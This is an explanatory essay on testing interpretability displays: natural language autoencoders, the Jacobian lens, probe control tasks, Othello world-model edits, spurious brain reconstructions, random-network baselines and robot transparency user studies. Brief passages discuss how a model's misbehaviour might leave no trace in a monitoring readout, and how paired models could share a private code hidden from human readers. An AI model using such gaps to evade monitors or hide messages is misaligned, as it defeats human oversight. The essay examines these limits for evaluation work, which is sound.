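Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) concedes that the outputs of sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs are still complex. The method it introduces produces ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. The first receives a list of activations $h$ and writes a description $z$. The second reads only the description and tries to rebuild the list. Training reduces the average of

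$$\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2$$

where AR is the second copy. The descriptions eventually preserved enough for it to recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

One of the method's successes was helping researchers investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian during tests. The descriptions kept mentioning a Russian speaker long before the model had produced any Russian. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English but still had answers in the original language.

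However, the descriptions also contain invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description included a chronicle that the text never mentioned. This is another case of the brick-wall problem, in which a trained decoder adds details that usually accompany the little information in the state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were right more often than specifics, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred over several neighbouring tokens. They could check only claims about the input text, because there is no transcript of what the model was "thinking".

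The form of the text also comes from training. Before the main training, the researchers taught the first copy to imitate summaries written by another Claude model, and its descriptions kept the summaries' style of short paragraphs with bold headings. The headings therefore don't show that the activations are organised that way. The two copies could also have developed a private code that human readers would miss. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions and translated them into French. The rebuilt activations got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

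An edited description can be used to change what the model does. In one case, Opus 4.6 was given the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the description said the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description and turned both versions back into activations. When they added the difference between the two to the model's state, the model switched to "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

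### Words the model is ready to say

The most ambitious display of 2026 is also computationally one of the simplest. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July, turn each state inside a model into a ranked list of single tokens. They call the method the Jacobian lens, after the table of gradients that it uses:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

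$h_{\ell,t}$ is the model's list of numbers at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. The gradient measures how a small change to this list would affect the final layer, at the same token or any later one. The researchers average this over a thousand prompts. $W_U$ is the model's table for turning its final list into a score for every token. The other two functions only rescale the numbers.

Averaging over prompts separates what a state is about from how it affects the output for one prompt. Suppose a direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.3 in each of three prompts. It raises the score of "eight" by 0.6 in the one that asks about legs and has no effect on "eight" in the other two. The average increase is 0.3 for "spider" and 0.2 for "eight", so the lens ranks "spider" first.

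The display's main part is a table with the prompt's tokens along one axis, the layers along the other, and the top-ranked word in each cell. A viewer can pin a word and follow its rank across the table. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting deeply, the words "halfway" and "done" appeared in the table, though neither was in the prompt or the answer. The readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in the last few they switch to the next word of the output.

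Gurnee and colleagues swapped these words to find out whether the model uses them. When the model reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. The researchers measured how far the state pointed in the "spider" and "ant" directions, then exchanged the two amounts without changing the rest of the state. The answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

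Swapping the middle step (the animal) worked only in earlier layers than swapping the answer (the number) did, by about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the model uses the animal to work out the number, rather than that the "ant" direction simply contains some "6".

At any moment only about 25 of these word directions are meaningfully active, and together they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. The display therefore leaves out most of the state, but for some tasks it seems to keep the part that matters for the answer. In another test, the researchers built a direction for each middle step without using the lens, then split it into a part the lens can express and a remainder. Swapping the first part, which held about 10% to 15% of the variation, changed the answer on 61% of prompts. Swapping the much larger remainder changed it on 28%, and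 on only 6% when they stopped the change from spreading back into the word directions.

The researchers also list limits of the lens. It has no entry for a concept without a single-token name, so "prompt injection" appears as two words. It doesn't show how concepts relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" would look the same whatever the model had concluded about them. Some readouts make no sense, and the researchers don't know what causes a concept to enter the list. Most of the evidence so far comes from Anthropic's own models, though *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, tries to reproduce a small example on an open model.

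The most instructive results for readers of such displays come from tasks that needed the same information in different ways. In the first four rows below, the model read a passage in, say, Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French". In the last two, it read text with lines of a certain length, and they swapped the numbers.

| Task | Is the information in the readout? | Does the swap change the result? |
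|---|---|---|
| Name the language | yes | yes |
| Name a famous author in that language | yes | yes |
| Continue the passage | yes | no |
| Notice a sentence in another language | yes | no |
| State the length of a line | yes | yes |
| Continue the text, breaking lines at the right length | almost never | no |

When the model continues a Spanish passage, the readout shows the word "Spanish", but the model writes Spanish with or without it. When the model breaks lines, it must be tracking their length in some form, but the readout usually shows no number. Gurnee and colleagues think a harmful habit might likewise become automatic enough to leave no trace in the readout, and they don't claim that watching the readout would be enough to catch a misbehaving model.

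## How can we test what a display says about the machine?

Nils Nilsson and his colleagues at the Stanford Research Institute built Shakey, a wheeled robot with a television camera, in the late 1960s. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes what observers could see on a monitor while Shakey examined a box. A dark blur appeared, lines traced its edges, and then the program classified the shape as a box. Shakey would have identified the box just as well with the monitor unplugged, because it had no inner viewer who needed the pictures, though observers could easily take them for a view into the robot's mind.

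Shakey's program calculated the edges as numbers and used them to tell boxes from pyramids, whether or not a screen displayed them. Unplugging the monitor shows that the screen was unnecessary, but it can't show what the numbers do because it leaves them unchanged. To find that out, an engineer would have to delete an edge from the stored data and check whether Shakey still recognised the box.

Each of the four questions about a display needs its own kind of test, and a display can pass one test and fail another.

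### Did the probe read the answer or learn it?

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to estimate how accurate a probe could be by learning the answers itself instead of reading them from the state. They studied ELMo, a language network that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers. In the real task, the probe used this list to identify the word's part of speech from 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb.

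ELMo cannot have learned these tags, because the researchers made them up afterwards. A probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores the probe's selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
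| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes predict real parts of speech about equally well. The one with 1,000 hidden units predicts random tags nearly as well, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is little evidence about ELMo. Cutting it to 10 units lowers its accuracy by a tenth of a point on the real tags and by 12 points on the random ones. The usual way to restrain a probe was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of it during training, but this did not reliably help.

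Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe identifies parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity is higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that this alone helps a probe that memorises.

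The method has critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English, but always has the same tag in a control task. The best possible model for the control task therefore only memorises, so the control task is unlike the real task it is supposed to check. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a new kind of probe that scored 74% on random tags. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite.

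Control tasks are still standard in 2026, and they are safest as a warning. Barez and colleagues take low selectivity to mean that we can't tell where a probe's accuracy came from. The state may still have the property.

An experimenter can show without a probe that a state lacks some piece of information, by finding two situations that differ in that respect but produce the same state. Weinstein, Alshammari and colleagues (2024) build a theory on this idea in *An Internal Model Principle For Robots*. They call a robot in its surroundings "surpriseless" if no two series of movements can leave it in the same internal state but with different sensor readings. The toy robot's three hidden units would fail such a test, because they hold the same numbers beside the wall as beside the jutting box, though the front-left distance differs. This one pair is enough to prove that no decoder can recover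 that distance from the hidden units.

Weinstein and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the internal states of a surpriseless robot mirror the structure of its surroundings. This can happen even when producing such a structure is not the system's goal. A structural likeness between a state and the world is therefore a reason to go on to the next test, but, as they warn, it doesn't make the state a representation of the world.

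### Editing the board

The best-known test of use involves the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model to predict a legal next move, using 20 million games of random legal moves written as lists of squares such as "A4". They gave it no board, rules or information about colours.

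Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check that it had not simply memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without the quarter of all possible games that begin with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. That copy made an illegal prediction only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the model's activations. At the model's best layer, a probe with a hidden layer got only 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. A program could use the trained model's activations to draw the board with nearly every square correct.

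To find out whether the model used this board, Li and colleagues edited it. They picked one disc, say a white one on E6, and changed the activations $x$ in small steps until the probe read it as black:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha\, \frac{\partial L(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the board that the probe reads, $B'$ is the board the researchers want it to read, $L$ measures the difference between them, and $\alpha$ sets the size of each step. The researchers then let the model continue. If $N$ moves were legal on the edited board, they compared those moves with the model's top $N$ predictions and counted the illegal moves among the predictions and the legal moves missing from them.

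After the edits, the model's predictions averaged 0.12 errors across 1,000 positions, judged by the edited boards. Its predictions from before the edits averaged 2.68 errors against the same boards. This is strong evidence that the model uses the information the probe found. The probe had learned only about discs and the edits specified no moves, but the model's moves changed to those that the new disc made legal.

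Li and colleagues had to repeat the edit after each layer, five times in all. In the case they illustrate, the disc returned to its original colour one layer after they changed it, probably because later layers also draw on information from earlier moves, which they had not edited.

The same technique produces a display that also tests whether the model uses the information shown. For each square, the program changes the disc in the model's state, records how much the probability of the model's chosen move falls, and colours the square according to the size of the fall. For the model trained on random games, the bright squares are almost exactly those that make the move legal. For a model trained on championship games, many other squares are bright too, which makes sense if it had learned something about strategy.

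### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues had also tried linear probes, but these misclassified at least 20% of squares, not much better than on an untrained network. They concluded that the model did not represent the board in a simple linear form. A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the choice of labels had caused the poor results. A linear probe trained to classify each disc as black or white was right about 75% of the time, while one trained to classify it as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent was right up to 99.6% of the time.

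The reason is simple arithmetic. Let $m$ be 1 for a disc of the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let $p$ be 1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. The colour of the disc, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

$$c = m \times p$$

A linear probe can only weight numbers and add them up, and no weighted sum of $m$ and $p$ gives their product. On average, about 53% of the squares are empty. A probe that identified every occupied square but guessed the colour of each disc at random would be right about 53 + 47/2 = 76.5% of the time. The black-and-white probe's accuracy was close to this, so it was probably detecting little more than whether a square was occupied.

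A probe with a hidden layer can multiply, which explains why Li and colleagues succeeded. But it also means that their probe computed "black" itself, by combining "mine" with whose turn it was.

Nanda and colleagues found a much simpler way to edit the board. To turn an opponent's disc into one of the player's own, they added the probe's "mine" direction to the activations at each layer. The average number of errors fell to 0.10, from 2.72 without the edit. They also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction, with an average of 0.02 errors.

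A designer has to choose a display's vocabulary before looking inside the machine. People describe an Othello board in black and white, but a researcher who tested only those words with a linear probe would have concluded that the model had no representation of the board worth displaying. Weinstein and colleagues urge roboticists to separate what a robot's internal states mean to its designers from what they mean to the robot, and they consider any assignment of meanings arbitrary. That seems too strong for Othello. The same board can be described by which pieces belong to the player about to move and which to the opponent. In that vocabulary, adding a single vector to the model's activations is enough to change its moves in the predicted way, which is a good reason to prefer it.

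*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extends the finding beyond one small model. It reports that seven language models trained on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, all learned the layout of the board and represented it with very similar features. This similarity is evidence about what the models' states carry, but only edits like the ones above can show how the models use those features.

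### How much behaviour does the picture account for?

A display that passes both tests can still leave out most of what determines the machine's behaviour. We can measure this directly by removing everything the display doesn't show, letting the machine run on what remains, and seeing how much its behaviour changes. The blindfolded Khepera robot was tested in this way when it drove using only its ten predicted numbers.

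The toy robot's icon would do poorly, because a robot that received only the icon would have to steer the same way with the wall at 20 cm and at 25 cm. When the robot receives its full readings, unit A is at 0.75 in one case and 0.68 in the other. If that difference affects the wheels, the icon-only robot will drift.

For language models, there is a standard score. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, calculate it for sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a model's activations from a list of features. They measure how much the model's prediction error (its loss) rises when the rebuilt activations replace the real ones, and divide this by the rise when zeros replace them. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the share of the model's performance that survives:

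$$R = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{rebuilt}} - L_{\text{real}}}{L_{\text{zeros}} - L_{\text{real}}}$$

Suppose the loss is 3.0 with the real activations, 3.2 with the rebuilt ones and 10.0 with zeros. Then $R$ is 1 − 0.2/7, or 97%. This high score partly reflects the very low standard set by zeros, which ruin the model's predictions. If replacing every state with the average state gave a loss of 4.0, the same features would score only 80% against that baseline. To interpret "97% recovered" beside a display, a reader needs to know what counted as 0%.

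The average can also hide situations where the machine works differently. Nanda and colleagues checked at which layer the Othello model's board first became completely correct, and at which layer its moves did. If the model always worked out the moves from the board, the board should come first. But from about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes correct before the board, increasingly so towards the end. Nanda and colleagues suspect the model has a shortcut. Late in the game, most of the few empty squares are legal moves anyway, so it may not need the whole board to find them.

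Yet edits to the board still worked in the endgame, with an average of only 0.11 errors. The model apparently uses both the board and something else. Testing only whether the model uses the board would not have revealed that it also uses something else.

### A decoder that guesses well

The last question, what the display added, is the hardest to test when a trained decoder draws the picture, because a good decoder's additions are usually true.

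Imagine a building where shadows gather along the walls. Two properties of a scene are how near the wall is and how dark the floor is. We measure both in standard deviations from their average, so each has a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The robot's state contains the nearness of the wall, $x$, and nothing at all about the floor, $y$. An engineer trains a decoder to draw both, using the squared error as the loss. The best it can do for the floor is

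$$\hat{y} = 0.9\,x$$

and the share of the floor's variance that this explains is

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(y - 0.9x)^2\big]}{\text{Var}(y)} = 1 - 0.19 = 0.81$$

(This assumes that the properties follow a bell curve. Otherwise, 0.9$x$ is the best guess that a linear decoder can make.)

The decoder explains 81% of the variation in something that the state does not contain. An engineer who tested it on new scenes from the same building would probably be satisfied with it. Suppose somebody then puts a lamp beside a wall. The wall is very near, at 2, and the floor is lighter than average, at −1. The decoder draws the wall correctly but gives the floor a value of 1.8, which is deep shadow.

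A random sample of ordinary scenes would almost certainly never contain this one. When the wall is at 2, the floor is typically within 0.44 of 1.8, so −1 is more than six standard deviations away. The engineer has to bring the lamp. Several other tests are possible, but they don't all catch the fault:

| Test | Floor variance explained | Does it expose the guess? |
|---|---|---|
| New scenes from the same building | 81% | no |
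| States shuffled, so that each goes with the wrong scene | −81% | no |
| Scenes with lamps placed so that walls and shadows are unrelated | −81% | yes |
| Scenes in which the wall is always equally near | 0% at best | yes |

(A negative score means that the decoder does worse than one that always draws an average floor.)

Shuffling the states is a common and useful check because it catches a decoder that doesn't use them. It doesn't catch this decoder, which uses the state's information about the wall to draw the floor. Its score drops sharply when the states are shuffled, just as the score of a decoder that draws only what the state contains would.

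*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a version of the last test in the table. Its probes predict whether patching will succeed, meaning that a state copied from a language model's written reasoning into another run will recover the right result. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early a state came. To check for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled only among states from the same position. All 50 of the main probes scored higher than their controls, so they were evidently detecting something besides position.

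A modern image generator would make the guess harder to spot. It would draw one plausible shadow for a given wall, with natural variation, instead of the average shadow. The picture would look more lifelike, but it would explain less of the variance (62% instead of 81%) because its random variation doesn't match the real variation. The generator does allow one extra check. If we draw the same state several times, anything that changes between drawings cannot have come from the state, though the rest may still be a guess.

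### Convincing pictures from shuffled brains

Neuroscientists have run into this problem when reconstructing what people see from their brain activity. A person looks at photographs in a brain scanner, a program translates the brain activity into image features, and a generator turns the features into a picture. Some recent pictures look strikingly like the photographs.

Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, re-examined two methods that use text-to-image generators to reconstruct what a person saw from recorded brain activity. Both did well on the dataset their developers used, where the test photographs resemble the training ones. On another dataset, whose designers chose test images unlike the training images, the pictures were still realistic but much less accurate. When people had looked at simple geometric shapes, the methods produced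 realistic images that looked nothing like the shapes.

An older, simpler method reproduced the shapes faithfully from the same scans, so the scans did contain information about the shapes. The newer methods lost that information and replaced it with realistic detail.

Shirakawa and colleagues also took the brain data for the test photographs and shuffled each measurement separately across the photographs, so that the data no longer had anything to do with what the person was looking at. They fed this into one of the methods, generated five pictures for each photograph, and kept the one most similar to the photograph, as that method's developers had done. The results were still convincing. The information had come in through the selection, since nobody can pick the most similar picture without having the right answer at hand. (The other method's developers had not selected pictures in this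 way.)

Two later papers propose stricter checks. In *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a program uses the reconstruction to pick out the photograph that the person saw from 100 candidates. In the paper's worked example, the program picks the right photograph about 90% of the time when the reconstruction is genuine. When it is spurious, the rate falls towards 1%, provided that the candidates are so alike that knowing "it was a train" doesn't help. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026) recommends giving the generator the true features of a known image instead of features decoded from brain data. If the generator can't reproduce the image from these, it limits the accuracy of the whole system, however good the brain data are.

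Both checks would work on a robot. To test a decoder that draws the view predicted by a world model, an engineer could collect 100 scenes of the same kitchen that differ only in where the cup stands, then try to tell the scenes apart using only the drawings.

### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions shown. They had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. If 1,000 spots contain only noise and each has a 5% chance of passing the test, about 50 will pass.

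*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining neural networks have the same weakness. The researchers set all the weights of BERT, a language network, at random and then gave it 300 sentences from film reviews. Some patterns in the activations still correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe could predict this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests removes the false correlations, but it doesn't help with the harder cases, in which an effect is much larger than chance but no larger than in a random network.

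The remedy is to run the whole method again on networks with random weights, as Adebayo and colleagues did with saliency maps. The paper notes that 20 such networks are enough for a basic statistical test. The probability that the trained network would score higher than all 20 by luck is 1 in 21, just under 5%.

Heap and colleagues ran this comparison for sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models of several sizes and on copies with randomised weights. A separate language model wrote a label for each feature in a sample, then had to use the label to tell correctly highlighted words from incorrectly highlighted ones. On the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. A panel of well-labelled features could therefore come from an untrained network.

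Many features in the random networks respond to one particular word, and a label that names that word is correct. Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network may pass on structure already in the text. Its state does carry the word, so the display passes the first test. But the comparison shows that the network need not have learned anything to produce the display.

The comparison also showed a sign of learning that the label score did not reflect. In the trained models, features in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in the random models, features in every layer responded to only one or a few words. On the smallest models, though, the label score was also noticeably lower for the random versions.

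### States that never occur

Interventions are the best evidence of use, but they can mislead in both directions.

A machine may still use what was edited even if the edit doesn't change its behavior. Suppose the toy robot had a fourth hidden unit, D, which also responded to walls on the left, and that either A or D was enough to make it steer away. Setting just one of them to zero would have no visible effect, because the other would keep the robot off the wall. The robot would hit the wall only if both were set to zero. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and considers it common in large networks. It also cites work in which intervention methods found apparent mechanisms in random networks, so intervention results should be compared with results from untrained networks, just as probe results should.

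An edit that does change behaviour may have pushed the network into a state it never normally enters. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that a wide range of methods often do this, and mentions experiments that multiply a feature's value by up to 15. Unit A can never exceed 1. If an experimenter multiplied its value of 0.75 by 15 and the robot began to spin, this would show that A is connected to the wheels, but very little about what the robot does beside an actual wall.

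Even if each number stays within its normal range, the combination may be impossible. Suppose a network stores a robot's heading as a point on a circle, with north at (0, 1), east at (1, 0) and south at (0, −1). An experimenter who wants to turn the heading gradually from north to south might move the state along a straight line. Halfway there, the state would be (0, 0), which doesn't represent any heading. Both numbers are within their usual range, but the network has never steered from that state. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes a method that avoids this by finding the curve or surface on which a network's normal states lie and moving along it. In this example, the heading would pass through east or west.

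This conflicts somewhat with the advice to use unusual inputs. The lamp beside the wall exposes the decoder because the combination is rare, but a network may also behave oddly when someone creates a rare combination inside it. Half of Li and colleagues' 2,000 test cases were boards that no legal game could produce, yet the model averaged only 0.06 errors on them, fewer than on the possible boards.

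A test can therefore be convincing even if it puts the network in an unnatural state. This one was convincing because the rules of Othello determine exactly which moves should appear and which should disappear, and a disrupted network would be very unlikely to get them right by chance. A prediction such as "the robot will behave differently" is a much weaker test, because almost any damage would make it come true.

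## Do people understand a robot better when they see its inner states?

Tests on a machine can show that a display is accurate, but not that anyone learns from it. In van Wijk's notation, these tests cover the image $I$ but not what happens in the viewer, $P(I, K)$. To study the viewer, researchers usually compare how well people understand a robot with and without the display.

The answer depends on what researchers measure. Suppose people watch the toy robot drive along its wall, with the icon on a screen beside it. Researchers could use a questionnaire to ask whether people feel better informed. They could also test whether people correctly predict that the robot will turn right when the wall bends towards it, or whether they notice that the front sensor has failed when the icon shows no bar for a box right in front of the robot. Someone can feel well informed and still get the prediction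 wrong or miss the failed sensor.

### A robot animal's moods and choices

MiRo is an animal-like robot whose control program is a highly simplified model of a mammal's brain. *A window into the robot 'mind'* (Buxton, Kerdegari and colleagues, 2019) describes a screen that shows this program as boxes joined by arrows, with live data in the boxes. The attention panel shows the robot's camera view, and clicking on it opens a map that highlights whatever is attracting the robot's attention, such as its toy ball. Another panel plots emotion, mood and sleepiness on a two-dimensional chart. A clock panel shows the robot's daily cycle, which affects its mood and determines when it sleeps.

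The action-selection panel shows how strongly the current situation calls for each action and how far a model of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, is releasing it. Several actions may have high values on the first measure, but only one should on the second. A person who pets the robot can watch its mood improve on the screen as its tail wags.

Buxton and colleagues expected the display to make MiRo's behaviour much clearer and to help refute the belief that MiRo is truly conscious. Their paper reports no user tests of either claim, only a plan to run some.

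### A plan that lights up

ABOD3, which Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017) describe in *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*, draws a robot's plan as a tree and highlights the parts the robot is using. Its authors tested it with R5, a small tracked robot that searches a pen for people. R5's plan has six "drives": Sleep, Protect Motors, Moving So Look (scan ahead while moving), Detect Human, Emergency Avoid and Roam. In outline, the drive in control at time $t$ is

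$$d^*(t) = \arg\max_{d \in R(t)} p_d(t)$$

where $R(t)$ is the set of drives whose conditions are met and $p_d$ is the priority of drive $d$. Roam is available whenever the robot is awake, but it has a low priority. When an infrared sensor detects a nearby obstacle, Emergency Avoid takes over, and the robot backs up and turns.

Each time the planning program runs part of the plan, it sends a message, and ABOD3 lights up that part. The program can run thousands of parts a minute, too many for a viewer to follow, so ABOD3 makes a part glow more brightly the more often the program runs it, then dims it over a period that the user can set. A part may still be glowing after the program has stopped running it.

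Plotting a plan like this is much easier to justify than drawing the state of a trained network, because the designers named the plan's parts in advance and the robot acts by running them. Researchers don't need a probe to find Emergency Avoid or an intervention to learn whether it affects the wheels. They would need both if they gave the same name to a direction in a trained network. Even a path that a robot draws for itself, as MolmoAct does, requires an intervention to test whether it affects the robot's movement.

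A designer's names can still be misleading. Detect Human responds to body heat, so an animal could also trigger it. As with the labels on a semantic map, a viewer can't tell from the name how reliable the recognition is.

### What ABOD3's viewers learned

*Improving Robot Transparency* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2017) reports two experiments. In the first, 45 people watched a five-minute video of R5 online, and 23 of them saw a version with the display. In the second, 55 adult visitors to a science centre watched the robot itself, 27 of them with the display on a large monitor. Everyone answered open questions, such as what the robot's task was and why its lights flashed, and the researchers scored the answers for accuracy.

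| | Video only | Video and display | Robot only | Robot and display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of answers (0–6) | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood its objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said it was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Rating of its intelligence (1–5) | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

The display improved accuracy in both experiments (p = 0.0065 and p = 0.0013). A common measure of effect size divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of scores within the groups. For the video experiment, this gives

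$$d = \frac{3.39 - 1.86}{1.79} \approx 0.86$$

and for the live one about 0.92. By convention, anything above 0.8 counts as large. But even with the display, people got little more than half marks on average. One participant with a science or engineering background wondered whether the robot was making a 3D map of the area.

People's sense of understanding did not always improve when their accuracy did. In the video experiment, the display nearly doubled the accuracy score but made no clear difference to how many people said they understood the robot's objective (p = 0.67). The researchers would have missed this improvement if they had only asked people whether they understood. When people watched the real robot, both measures rose.

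The display had no significant effect on ratings of the robot's intelligence. In the video experiment, it made people more likely to say that the robot was thinking, but this result was borderline (p = 0.050) and the live experiment did not confirm it (p = 0.50). Wortham and colleagues had expected the display to make people describe the robot in less human terms. This is a reason to doubt that MiRo's screen, which has a panel for emotion and mood, would make people less inclined to think the robot is conscious.

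It isn't clear which part of the display helped. The words "Detect Human" were on the screen, so some viewers may have read the answer to the question about the robot's task. To check this, the researchers could have given a third group a printed list of the six drives with no highlighting. Viewers may not have learned much from the highlighting. The display lit up Sleep whenever the robot in the video was resting, but only one of the 23 viewers gave this as the reason it stopped. The question about why it stopped was ambiguous, however, and the researchers left it out of the scores.

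In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers had a robot speak its choices aloud. They report that this improved understanding about as much as the visual display did, so a picture may not be necessary.

Participants in the two ABOD3 experiments were not asked what the robot would do next. To measure prediction, a researcher could pause the video as R5 approaches an obstacle and ask viewers which way it will move.

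### Icons and the rules behind them

In *Why robots should be technical* (2020), Hindemith, Vollmer and colleagues tested whether a display helps people explain a robot's errors. Their robot learned the names of objects. To teach it, a person said "Learn an object!", showed its camera a printed marker on a cup, and then said "This is a cup." An icon showed whether the robot was speaking, listening, scanning for a marker, storing a name or busy with something else. The display also included the robot's camera images and a chat window with the words the robot had recognised, so the experiment could not measure the effect of the icons alone.

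The analysis covered 122 online participants in the United States. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups: 29 saw the display, 38 saw a video explaining how the robot works, 31 saw both, and 24 saw neither. Everyone then watched three interactions that went wrong because the person talking to the robot made a mistake. In one, the marker faced the wrong way. In another, the person said "It is a cup", which the robot could not interpret. In the third, the person named the cup before showing it. The researchers marked each participant's explanation of each error as right or wrong.

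Across all three errors, people who saw only the display (p = 0.75) or only the explanatory video (p = 0.22) did not perform significantly differently from people who saw neither. People who saw both did better than each of the other groups (p = 0.004 or less). The paper gives no effect sizes for these comparisons. Hindemith and colleagues say the display alone made people worse at explaining two of the errors, but the differences from the group that saw neither were not significant (p = 0.66 and p = 0.25).

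The design of the robot suggests why the combination worked. The robot runs on a state machine, a fixed set of states with rules for moving between them:

$$s_{t+1} = \delta(s_t, x_t)$$

The icon shows the current state $s_t$, and a viewer can see and hear the input $x_t$. To explain what happens next, the viewer also needs the rule $\delta$, which the icon does not show. For example, when the person names the cup too early, the robot is waiting to scan a marker. Seeing that state helps only if the viewer also knows that the robot can't accept a name while in it. The explanatory video covered such rules, but without the display, people had to guess the robot's state.

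People who explained all three errors rated the robot as less human-like and easier to use than those who explained none. General interest in technology made no significant difference to how many errors people could explain.

The robot announced each failure aloud, so this study tested explaining errors rather than noticing them. Unannounced errors can be harder to spot. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed people videos of a robot moving objects and had them bet money on the robot or a coin toss after each one. People lost less confidence when the robot picked the wrong object or put it in the wrong place than when it fumbled or froze, and they took some of the wrong picks and placements for successes. A display of the robot's goal might have helped, since viewers could have compared the object it was trying to pick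 with the one it was supposed to pick.

### Showing the robot's guess

A recent experiment did display a robot's goal, or more exactly its guess at the user's goal. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, had 25 people use a joystick to steer a robot arm that also steered itself. The program guesses which object the person wants and combines the two commands:

$$u = (1 - \alpha)\,u_h + \alpha\,u_r$$

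Here $u_h$ is the person's command, $u_r$ is the program's, and $\alpha$ rises with the program's confidence in its guess. If a person steers left towards a cup at 10 cm per second while the program steers right towards a bottle at the same speed, and $\alpha$ is 0.6, the arm moves right at 2 cm per second, and without a display the person can only guess why.

The simplest display drew a box around the object the program had chosen. A fuller one drew boxes around all the candidates, with a confidence score for each. Of the two spoken versions, one named only the chosen object and the other also gave confidence scores. Everyone tried all four kinds of feedback. They also tried the same robot without feedback, and an arm that only followed the joystick.

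All four kinds of feedback increased the share of time in which the program's guess matched the person's goal, and the program changed its guess less often. The program was the same each time, so the improvement must have come from how people steered. This is good evidence that people can use a display to correct a robot's misunderstanding. The four kinds did not differ significantly, so adding confidence scores had no measurable benefit over showing the guess alone.

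People's preferences, however, differed between the two tasks. For putting groceries on a shelf, 52% liked the display with all the scores best. For sorting recycling on a more cluttered table, only 16% liked it best, and 48% preferred the single box. One participant said of the sorting task, "I did not even look at the labels or the numbers."

### Trust without better judgement

The same participants said that they trusted the robot more with visual feedback than with spoken feedback, and that the visual feedback helped them understand its plan better. Both differences were significant (p = 0.001). The experiment found no significant difference in how well people and the robot worked together, but with only 25 participants it could have missed a small one. Compared with no feedback, only the single box significantly raised trust, and only in the sorting task.

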